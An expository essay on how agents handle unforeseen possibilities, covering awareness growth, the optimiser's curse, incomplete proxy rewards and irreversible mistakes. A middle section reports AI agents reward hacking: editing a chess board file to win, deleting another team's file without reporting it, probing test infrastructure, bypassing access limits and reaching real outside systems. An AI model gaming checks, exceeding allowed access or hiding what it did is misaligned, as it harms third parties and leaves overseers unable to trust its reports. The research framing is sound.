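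The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not specify where the prior comes from either. The comparison is fair, but it does not settle what the agent should do. Once the irrigation controller learns that salt is possible, its choice depends on whether it assigns salt a probability above or below 57 percent, and reverse Bayesianism permits either.

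### Objections to keeping the old proportions

Learning of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of those already considered. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine that your partner claims to be working late, but you see her entering your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to their being warm friends, which you had also considered. Similarly, a controller that attributes a failed crop to either overwatering or pests should assign more probability to overwatering when it learns that overwatering can also do harm through salt.

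Becoming aware of something new sometimes only divides old possibilities more finely. For example, a filmgoer expects a foreign-language film that will be either a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner prefers films with easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she now considers a thriller more likely.

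A defender could split each story into two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of more possibilities without changing the proportions, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this split as artificial, because the agent receives no new evidence between the steps to explain the change in proportions.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a case where the rule prevents awareness from growing. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to each of them being the singer, and therefore 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then you realise there might be another tenant. "The singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" had equal probabilities, so under the rule they must stay equal. That leaves a probability of zero that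 the singer is the other tenant.

Steele and Stefánsson propose a restricted version of the rule, which keeps the proportion between two propositions only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between them. This solves the problem of the tenant, since Bob and the landlord can now lose probability equally. But Mahtani then gives a coin-toss example with the same formal structure. You believe that the tails side of every ten-pence coin shows a lion, and then learn that some show Stonehenge. The restricted rule keeps "heads" and "lion" equally probable, so giving Stonehenge any probability would push heads below one half, even though the coin is still fair. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction will work, and that the right answer depends on attitudes the person was already disposed to have towards the unconsidered possibility.

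Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that her cases require a theory of how the set of possibilities changes, which must come before any rule for assigning probabilities to the new set. Other theorists have loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to eliminate some old states, and Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, allow the relative likelihoods of old possibilities to change. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even slight doubts about its prior may appear to break the rule, because becoming aware of an event can lead it to adopt a different prior.

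The source of a discovery also matters. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer, such as a government ordering a new weapon, that has not thought of all the costs a contractor might face. A contractor with high costs has a reason to mention them, so the buyer learns something about the contractor from the disclosure itself. The buyer then keeps the old proportions between its probabilities only for the possibilities that it cannot rule out from what it has learned.

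When an agent adds a new possibility to its model, it can reasonably default to keeping the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same proportions, provided that the new possibility excludes the old ones and doesn't affect their relative likelihood. The agent has to judge in each case whether both conditions hold.

### When searching longer does not help

All these rules apply once the agent has discovered a possibility, but it may never do so. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that knows there may be actions it hasn't thought of. Its "explore" action leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The discovery probability, D(j, t), is the chance that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds if j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed.

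D can rise or fall over time, depending on the search. It rises when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because each spot they eliminate brings them closer to finding it. It may fall when someone looks for a mathematical proof, because they may become more doubtful that one exists.

In the paper's main example there is one state, one known action and one better action still to find. To put numbers on it, suppose the familiar way of running a farm earns 8 a season. The agent knows that exactly one better way exists and that it earns 10, but not what it is. The discovery probability is 1/(t + 1)², so the first three attempts have chances of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The probability that t attempts all fail is

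(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The product simplifies because its k-th factor equals k/(k + 1) times (k + 2)/(k + 1), so most terms cancel between neighbouring factors. The chance of failure is 75 percent after one attempt, 54.5 percent after ten and 50.05 percent after a thousand. It always stays above 50 percent, so the agent has at most a 50 percent chance of finding the better method, however long it searches. Its expected long-run reward is therefore at most 9 a season, compared with 10 for an agent that knew the method.

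The general theorem depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities for a single missing action. If each D(1, t) is below 1 and

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is finite,

then there is some fixed shortfall that no learning algorithm can guarantee to avoid. In the example, the sum is about 0.64. The theorem assumes that there are at least two states and that an undiscovered action could beat everything the agent can already do. It holds even if the agent knows all the states, the number of actions, the effects of the known actions and the highest possible reward. With only one state, as in the example, the sum has to be finite for the actual number of missing actions.

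If the sum of the discovery probabilities is infinite, the agent can learn to act almost optimally, and the paper gives an algorithm, URMAX, that does so. For instance, if the discovery probability on attempt t is 1/(t + 1), the chance that the first t attempts all fail is also 1/(t + 1), so the chance of at least one success in 99 attempts is 99 percent. Testing at random from a finite list of candidates also satisfies the condition, because the chance of success does not fall. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, later used the framework for a humanoid robot, which taught itself to walk forwards and backwards. They also restate the condition for learning in a reasonable time: the sum of the first T discovery probabilities must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of T.

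These results concern missing actions, but the same multiplication of probabilities applies to a search for missing hazards. If an engineer's chance of noticing an omission falls quickly enough from one review to the next, the chance of never noticing it stays above zero even with endless reviews.

The theorem is difficult to use because it takes D as given. The paper treats D as the agent's subjective probability of success, so an agent that overestimates it may stop searching too soon. Another example in the paper shows that a fruitless search can prove very little. Suppose each additional undiscovered action makes discovery harder, with D(j, t) = 1/(t + j), and the agent has no upper limit for j. After any number of failures, there is a possible world in which those failures were at least 90 percent likely and the agent is earning at most a tenth of what it could.

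Halpern, Rong and Saxena regard unknown states as a lesser problem, since an agent that arrives in one can then apply standard learning methods. They measure success by the average reward over unlimited time, which temporary losses do not affect.

### Giving an unknown state an average value

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that knows all its actions but only some of the states. When it reaches an unknown state, it initially gives that state the average value of the states it knows. If those are worth 6, 8 and 10, the new state starts at 8. The agent then corrects this estimate through experience.

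They measure performance by regret, which here means how much less reward the agent collects than the best policy of an agent that knew every state from the start. The agent lives through T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. With high probability, its total regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

apart from logarithmic factors. The first two terms are the bound for the algorithm they adapted, which assumes that the agent knows all the states. The third is the additional cost of unawareness. Once T is large, a hundred times as many episodes bring only about ten times as much regret, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

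Zhu and colleagues describe their bound as comparable with the best existing ones. They calculate that it matches the original algorithm's bound when the number of actions (A) is at least the number of steps times the number of states (H × S), which is unusual. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the third term of their bound is ten times as large as the first.

The guarantee relies on strong assumptions about the world, including that the agent returns to the same starting state after every episode. A disaster can therefore affect only the rest of that episode. This assumption suits a simulator, where a programmer can restore the ruined soil before each trial, but not a farm where harm occurs before the agent can expand its model to include it.

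A further assumption, the "homeland condition", is that with high probability no unknown state is worth more than the average of the known ones. It is named after an image of a spacecraft leaving its home planet. The algorithm needs this condition because it explores by optimism, keeping an estimate for each state that should be at least as high as the true value so that the agent doesn't neglect anything good. The average is a high enough estimate for unknown states only if they are no better than average. The condition sets no lower limit, so an unknown state can be as bad as the rewards allow.

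The proof also assumes that every action has some chance of leading from any state to any other. For a guarantee with 95 percent confidence over 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, that chance must be at least 0.4 percent, so the world can have no more than 244 states. The agent then very probably meets every state within the first 100 episodes, whereas salt appears only after years of flooding.

Even where the assumptions hold, the agent assigns the average to an unknown state only after reaching it. It did not include that state in its calculation when it chose the action that led there. The method therefore limits the losses from surprises over many repetitions but does not prevent the first one.

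### Cobras, dawn and an agent that expects surprises

Whether experience corrects a faulty model depends on which action the model recommends. Halpern and colleagues work this out for the colonial governor's cobra bounty. Their equations give the following utilities:

| Action | Utility the governor expects | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the bounty | −1 | −5 |
| Do nothing | −2 | −2 |

In the governor's model, the bounty makes residents hunt the cobras, the cobras disappear, and he loses only the 1 he pays out. In the true model, residents also breed them, so the number of cobras rises and he loses another 4. He is certain of his model, so he sees no value in experimenting and offers the bounty because it has the higher expected utility. Doing so happens to expose his error. If his model had given doing nothing the higher expected utility, he would have seen exactly what he expected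 and gone on believing that a bounty would get rid of the cobras.

The tribe with the dawn ritual, for example, expects a utility of 9 from a day that begins with the ritual and 0 from a day without it. Skipping the ritual is the only test that would correct the tribe's model, but the tribe expects that to be the worst thing it could do.

The governor believed that an increase in cobras was impossible, so he cannot use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs when he observes one. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent fallback beliefs for every observation it considers impossible. They supply the true model as the governor's fallback, so he withdraws the bounty. With a different fallback, he might conclude that the bounty was too small. They interpret the fallbacks as an analyst's description of how the agent will behave, which the agent need not anticipate. The framework can thus represent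 a successful revision, but it does not explain how the governor thinks of cobra farming.

Neither the governor nor the tribe considers that the model might be incomplete. Philosophers have often represented this possibility with a "catch-all" hypothesis, roughly "none of the above". The catch-all starts with a positive probability, which evidence could in principle raise. But applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation if "something else" were true, and that probability is hard to specify.

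Halpern and colleagues' own version bypasses that question by adding two numbers to the agent's calculation. The first, ξ(a), is the agent's probability that action a will lead to an observation it cannot explain. The second, v*, is its best guess at the value of what would follow. It then ranks actions by

value of a = ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (value of a if there is no surprise now)

For example, suppose the irrigation controller assigns no chance of a surprise to drip irrigation but a probability ξ to flooding. If v* is 40, flooding is worth 100 − 60ξ, and drip becomes the better choice once ξ exceeds one third. If v* is 120, any chance of a surprise makes flooding more attractive. Allowing for surprises can therefore make the agent more cautious or less cautious, depending on v*.

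Karni and Vierø (2016) provide axioms for a similar agent, which has beliefs about how likely it is to discover unknown consequences. It also assigns a utility to consequences that it cannot imagine and that may not exist. The axioms make its choices consistent, as Savage's do, but they don't make its guesses accurate.

Halpern and colleagues' formula includes a term for unforeseen consequences, but the size of that term comes entirely from guesses. The framework has a function for updating ξ after each observation but does not specify its form. It also uses the same v* for every action. If a controller had reason to think that flooding would cause worse but no more frequent surprises than drip irrigation, it could not include this in its calculation.

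## How searching for the best action finds unforeseen effects

An agent's estimates can be right on average and still be too high for the action it chooses. Suppose the irrigation controller compares ten designs that would all return 80. Its estimates miss by about 10 in either direction, so it might put one design at 72 and another at 95. The errors average zero across all designs, but the controller installs the design with the highest estimate, which it has nearly always overrated.

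### The optimiser's curse

As Smith and Winkler showed in *The optimizer's curse* (2006), this happens even if every single estimate is unbiased. To see why, write v for an option's true value and V for the agent's estimate of it. Call the option with the highest true value "best" and the option with the highest estimate "chosen". By definition,

V(chosen) ≥ V(best) and v(chosen) ≤ v(best)

and therefore

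V(chosen) − v(chosen) ≥ V(best) − v(best)

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, which averages zero. The left-hand side, the amount by which the agent overrates its choice, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the errors can ever change which option the agent picks.

The size of the effect is easiest to work out for two equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors X and Y, each with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the option with the larger error, and

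larger of X and Y = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2, and its average absolute size is 2/√π, or about 1.13. Half of that is 0.56, so the agent overrates its choice by 0.56 standard deviations on average. For n options the average is

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a single error falls below x.

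| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | Winner's average estimate if all are worth 80 and the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 85.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 95.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 105.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 112.4 |

The controller with ten designs therefore expects about 95 and gets 80. With a thousand designs, it would expect about 112 and still get 80.

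The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more, because estimation errors then change the choice less often. With two options whose true values lie d standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.56 × e^(−d²/4) standard deviations, which is 0.44 when d is 1 and 0.06 when d is 3. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in a 2007 correction to their paper's simulated figures.

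If all the estimates are equally reliable, the action with the highest estimate is still the best choice on the available evidence, and the optimiser's curse only makes the agent overestimate its value. The curse leads to bad choices when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the less reliable ones have larger errors and so are more likely to be the highest.

### The Bayesian correction and its limit

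Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before making it. Suppose the true values of irrigation designs vary around a mean of μ with a standard deviation of τ, and an estimate V has an error with a standard deviation of σ. If both distributions are normal, the corrected value is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (V − μ)

Let μ be 80 and τ be 10. A novel design has an estimate of 100 with a σ of 10, and a familiar design has an estimate of 95 with a σ of 3. The correction lowers the novel design's estimate to 90 and the familiar design's to 93.8, so the controller should install the familiar design.

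A corrected value is the average true value of all the designs that would have produced such an estimate. This average already accounts for lucky high estimates, so an agent that picks the design with the highest corrected value will not be disappointed on average. The correction only works if the agent has the right probability distributions, and the lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) raises the question of where it would get them.

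The correction barely helps the original irrigation controller, whose model leaves out salt. With a σ of 5, its estimate of 100 for flooding falls only to 96, which still beats drip irrigation by a wide margin. If the controller gathers more data about early harvests and σ falls to 1, the corrected value rises to 99.8. The formula corrects only for random errors, and the error from salt isn't random. A much lower prior mean for flooding would solve the problem, but the controller would need some reason to single out flooding.

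Searching through more options makes an omission of this kind more harmful. Suppose 99 percent of designs are worth 80, as the model predicts. The other 1 percent salt the soil, which the model leaves out, so their modelled value is 100 when their true value is 65.1. A controller that installs a design at random salts the soil 1 percent of the time. A controller that installs the design with the highest modelled value salts it 9.6 percent of the time when it compares ten designs, 63 percent with a hundred, and over 99 percent with five hundred. The average true return falls from 79.9 for the random choice to 65.2 for the search through five hundred.

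Benefits that the model leaves out do not make up for this, because a design with an omitted benefit looks worse than it is and the controller tends to pass it over.

### The unforeseen maximum

Even an agent with an accurate model may earn its reward in a way its designer never considered, as the controller did when it dried up the neighbours' wells. In *Unforeseen maximum*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. Its designers expect it to make people happy, but it could produce far more smiles by turning all matter within reach into microscopic smiling faces.

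Each option can be scored by U, the reward the designer gives the AI, and by W, how good the option is by the designer's own standards. The designer thinks through a set of options and finds that option a has the highest U. Option a also has a high W, so the designer concludes that maximising U is a good goal. The AI searches a larger set, which contains an option b the designer did not think of. If U(b) is greater than U(a), the AI chooses b, even if W(b) is terrible.

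Yudkowsky's main example comes from a 2009 conference, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for progress in compressing what it observes. Compressing data means describing it in fewer bits, which a learner can do by finding a pattern in it. For example, a learner that discovers the law of gravity can replace long tables of planetary positions with a short formula and a few starting values. Schmidhuber expected this reward to motivate science and art.

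Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts highly regular strings of ones and zeros with a random secret key, then reveals the key. If the device encrypts a million zeros, the result looks random without the key, and the AI needs about a million bits to record it. Once the AI has the key, a few hundred bits are enough. The AI has gained nearly a million bits of compression without learning anything about the world, and it can repeat this as fast as the device runs.

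Only the designer is surprised in this story, and a better model of the world would just make the AI more likely to think of the device.

Yudkowsky suggests that designers miss such options because people tend to search for plans that are normal and good by their own standards, and the encryption device is neither. Early testing may not reveal the problem either, because a weaker system has fewer options. If the designer notices option b and adds a penalty for it, the next-highest-scoring option may be a close variant that the penalty doesn't cover.

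The encryption device example shows that maximising this particular reward leads to a bad result, at least for an AI that could build such a device. It doesn't show how common such rewards are or how much harm they do.

### Rewards that omit part of what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about incomplete rewards in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each. A resource limit prevents all the attributes from rising together. The designer gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises it.

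Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. The people involved value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of these four attributes. Because attention is limited, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, so that U is 18.8. As the system shifts attention towards the rewarded attributes, revenue and engagement, U first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement have reached 7.1 and the other two have dropped to zero. A designer who checked only the early results would see a clear improvement.

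The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one a little more and use the freed resources to earn more reward. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable.

The main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for maximising an incomplete proxy for utility, U, to be disastrous. The condition is that for every level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u form a bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes U down to that level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy without this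 guaranteed loss.

One way to meet the condition is for each attribute to have diminishing returns. Let x be a farm's harvest and y the health of its soil, both measured from today's levels, with the resource limit x + y ≤ 0 and

U = (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y))

Today x, y and U are all zero. A robot rewarded only for harvests lowers y to its minimum and raises x by the same amount.

| Lowest possible soil health | Final utility |
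|---|---|
| −1 | −1.1 |
| −3 | −18.1 |
| −5 | −146.4 |

Each extra unit of harvest adds less to U than the one before, and each extra unit of lost soil subtracts more. If U were x + y, the condition would fail. The gain from each unit moved from soil to harvest would equal the loss, so U would stay at zero however many units the robot moved.

The proof covers any method of optimisation, but it assumes that the designer never changes the proxy and that the robot optimises it completely. It doesn't establish how low the omitted attributes can go in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility can rise if the robot leaves the omitted attributes alone, or if people keep updating the reward to cover what currently matters most. The second approach works only if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*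 (2026) lists the theorem in its related work, with other research on limiting how hard a system optimises.

### Cheating by current AI agents

Researchers have measured how often AI agents exploit rewards and tests in ways designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

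In 2025, the research group Palisade asked language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than they were. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game but hacked the environment in 88 percent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs. The models correctly predicted what editing the file would do. The instruction was incomplete because it asked for a win and relied on the model to understand that it had to win by playing.

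The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

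| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The sample is small, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of closely ranked models is uncertain. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance.

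In one of the scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan had foreseen the harm, since it wrote the scenario to catch such behaviour, but a manager who gave an agent the same task at work might not foresee it. The agent's actions would look the same whether it failed to predict the other team's loss or predicted it and gave it no weight.

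Agents sometimes recognise a problem with an action and take it anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to monitor agents during its tests of hacking skills, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested attempted to cheat some of the time. In some runs, a model's written reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it. In others, the reasoning didn't mention the issue. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

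A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently that it ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI had not foreseen the mistake or this route, but its security measures prevented any damage.

### Forbidding the known shortcuts

If a shortcut is available only because designers forgot to forbid it, they could add a rule against it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether such rules work by giving 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and auditing all 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1 percent of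 tasks honestly.

The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and for four models an instruction increased cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for published solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. This resembles Yudkowsky's prediction that an agent will move to a variant that the penalty doesn't cover, although the instructions prevented most of the cheating. Efroni's benchmark addresses the same question by building detectable loopholes into tasks, including some that the instructions do not anticipate.

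A team of agents can find a shortcut that most of its members would not have found or used alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. A designer who expected rejection to stop the behaviour would not have foreseen that other agents learn the method from the rejected example.

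### Effects outside the test

Some unintended actions have affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its model Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

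When Claude got around a fee or a limit, it achieved the result it intended, so it was Anthropic that failed to foresee the result. The forms are harder to classify, because Claude knew what it was submitting but may not have considered what would happen once the form was received.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models, working from false information, gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent that believed the instructions would have expected its attacks to affect only simulated machines. The people running the tests also believed there was no internet access, so they did not foresee the harm. Anthropic later searched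 about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as serious as these.

When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately enabled internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers knew about the connection but did not foresee how the model would use it.

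Reports from ordinary users are more numerous and less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 622 of them, or 17.2 percent, as destructive actions, and rated 121 of all the incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did what they wanted, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm. But nearly all the complaints come from users who had not foreseen what the agent would do.

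### Whether AI systems maximise anything

Current AI systems may not maximise expected utility, and some arguments for expecting future systems to do so have serious gaps.

One such argument is about exploitation. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap around this circle, until it has the item it started with and less money. Capable systems would presumably avoid guaranteed losses. If every violation of the axioms behind expected utility theory exposed an agent to such a loss, a capable system would satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility.

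Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, shows that this argument fails at the axiom of continuity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, the axiom requires it to give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough. An agent that refuses to accept any risk of C, however small, violates the axiom. Such an agent would pay a penny to eliminate a 10 percent risk of C, and the same to eliminate a risk of one in a billion. This may be unwise, but each penny buys a lower risk, so the agent has not accepted a guaranteed loss. Bales doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid this weaker kind of exploitation.

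His argument removes one reason to expect AI systems to be maximisers, but it does not show that they will be anything else. He also notes that the claim is only about behaviour. A system could act as if it maximised expected utility without ever calculating expected utilities.

Another objection is that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that pursues reward, or even represents it. The training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters so that actions which earned reward become more likely. After training, the system may keep acting in ways that earned reward in the past, even when a new action would earn more.

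The measurements of cheating partly support this objection. A system that cared only about its test score would take every shortcut that it noticed and expected to work. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs of the same scenarios. AISI likewise found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and concluded that training details have a large effect. However, a maximiser would also behave honestly if it expected the testers to catch it, so a low rate of cheating doesn't rule one out.

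Neither objection applies to the optimiser's curse, which arises whenever anyone picks the option with the highest estimate, whether or not they have a utility function. A company that chose among Kouremetis's 22 models by pass rate would tend to pick one whose rate was inflated by cheating. In individual models, cheating inflated the rate by up to five times.

An unforeseen maximum can still arise through training, which is itself a search through possible behaviours. The training algorithm strengthens the behaviours that earn the most reward. If a loophole earns reward, the system learns to use it, whether or not it has any goal of its own. The designer can be surprised by the result, just as Schmidhuber was. Learning to use a loophole may also affect the system's other behaviour. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during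 training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

The omitted-attributes theorem is harder to apply to current systems because it requires something to keep raising the proxy until it can go no higher, whether or not the robot calculates expected utilities. An agent that deletes a few files and stops because its task is finished doesn't meet that condition. A recommendation system that its owners retrain every week to increase engagement comes closer, even if the system has no goals, because the owners keep optimising it.

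## Mistakes that cannot be undone

An irreversible mistake is an action that causes a loss no later action can recover. The owners of a recommendation system can correct this week's error when they retrain it next week, but an irrigation controller that lets salt ruin its soil cannot undo the damage. Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents assume that irreversible mistakes cannot happen.

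These guarantees usually limit a learner's regret, its shortfall in reward against a reference policy. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which means total regret may grow, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A learner can achieve this by trying everything and remembering what worked, provided that each failed experiment loses only a limited amount of reward.

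### How theorists rule out irreversible mistakes

A common assumption is that the environment is "communicating", meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) adopts it explicitly so that the agent can always recover from a wrong action. The environment's diameter measures how long recovery can take. It is the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart, by the best route.

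If a farmer can wash the salt out of a field by flushing it for ten seasons without a crop, then salting the field loses about ten harvests. If nothing can restore the soil, the diameter is infinite, and a regret bound that depends on the diameter no longer limits the loss. Researchers still assume that every state can be reached from every other, for instance in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025).

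Other theorists return the agent to a starting state after every episode, as Zhu and colleagues do in their model of unknown states. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that both approaches suit only tasks where no mistake is fatal or where many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Surgery and spacecraft control meet neither condition, unless a simulator can reproduce everything that matters.

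Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a more general condition called recoverability. They compare an agent that behaves as badly as possible until time t, then switches to the best policy, with one that followed the best policy all along. Recoverability requires the difference between their prospects to shrink to zero as t grows. Without this condition, even a fully informed agent can have regret that grows in proportion to time, because discounting makes it short-sighted. For example, if flooding ruined the soil after sixteen seasons instead of ten, a controller that knew this would value flooding at 81.5 and drip irrigation at 80, so it would choose flooding. From the seventeenth season on, it would earn 8 less per season than it would have with drip irrigation.

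### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a simple example to show why some such assumption is necessary. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where every later step brings a reward of 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every later step brings 0. The agent can never leave either place.

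Consider two possible worlds, one where the left action leads to Heaven and one where the right action does. Before its first move, the agent has seen nothing that could tell it which world it is in. Whatever its method, it therefore chooses left with the same probability p in both. If the first step itself earns nothing, the expected regret over T steps is

(1 − p)(T − 1) if left leads to Heaven, and p(T − 1) if right does.

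The two regrets add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the worlds the regret is (T − 1)/2 or more. Over 1,001 steps, that is a loss of at least 500 out of a possible 1,000. Choosing by coin toss achieves this figure, and no agent can do better, however intelligent. Hutter had already used a similar pair of environments in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, his original report on AIXI.

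A prior would give the agent a reason to choose one action, but the choice is only as good as the prior. An AIXI agent with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior avoids new actions because it expects them to lead to a hell that does not exist. In the Heaven or Hell problem the danger is real, but the agent has no better evidence of it than the AIXI agent has of its nonexistent hell.

### When an agent in Hell counts as optimal

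Under some definitions of success, entering Hell hardly matters. Every action there earns 0, so at every remaining step the agent does as well as the best policy available from that point on. Plaut and colleagues describe this as defining regret relative to prior errors. By the same standard, the irrigation controller performs perfectly once its soil is dead, because no other controller could grow anything there either.

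Asymptotic optimality, which Thompson sampling and Inq guarantee, only requires the agent's performance to approach the best that is still possible from its present position. Leike and colleagues warn that this gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps, states that permanently limit its reward. Worse, the agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a large reward.

A similar flaw affects the standard definition of regret in online learning, where an algorithm makes a series of choices and an opponent sets the loss for each one. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes an opponent that responds only to the learner's first action. If the learner starts with a particular action, y, its loss is 1 at every later step whatever it does. Otherwise its loss is always 0. The standard definition measures how much the learner would have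 reduced its loss by changing its action at each step, with its earlier actions left as they were. No such change would have helped here, so a learner that started with y has zero regret even though it incurs the maximum loss from the second step onwards.

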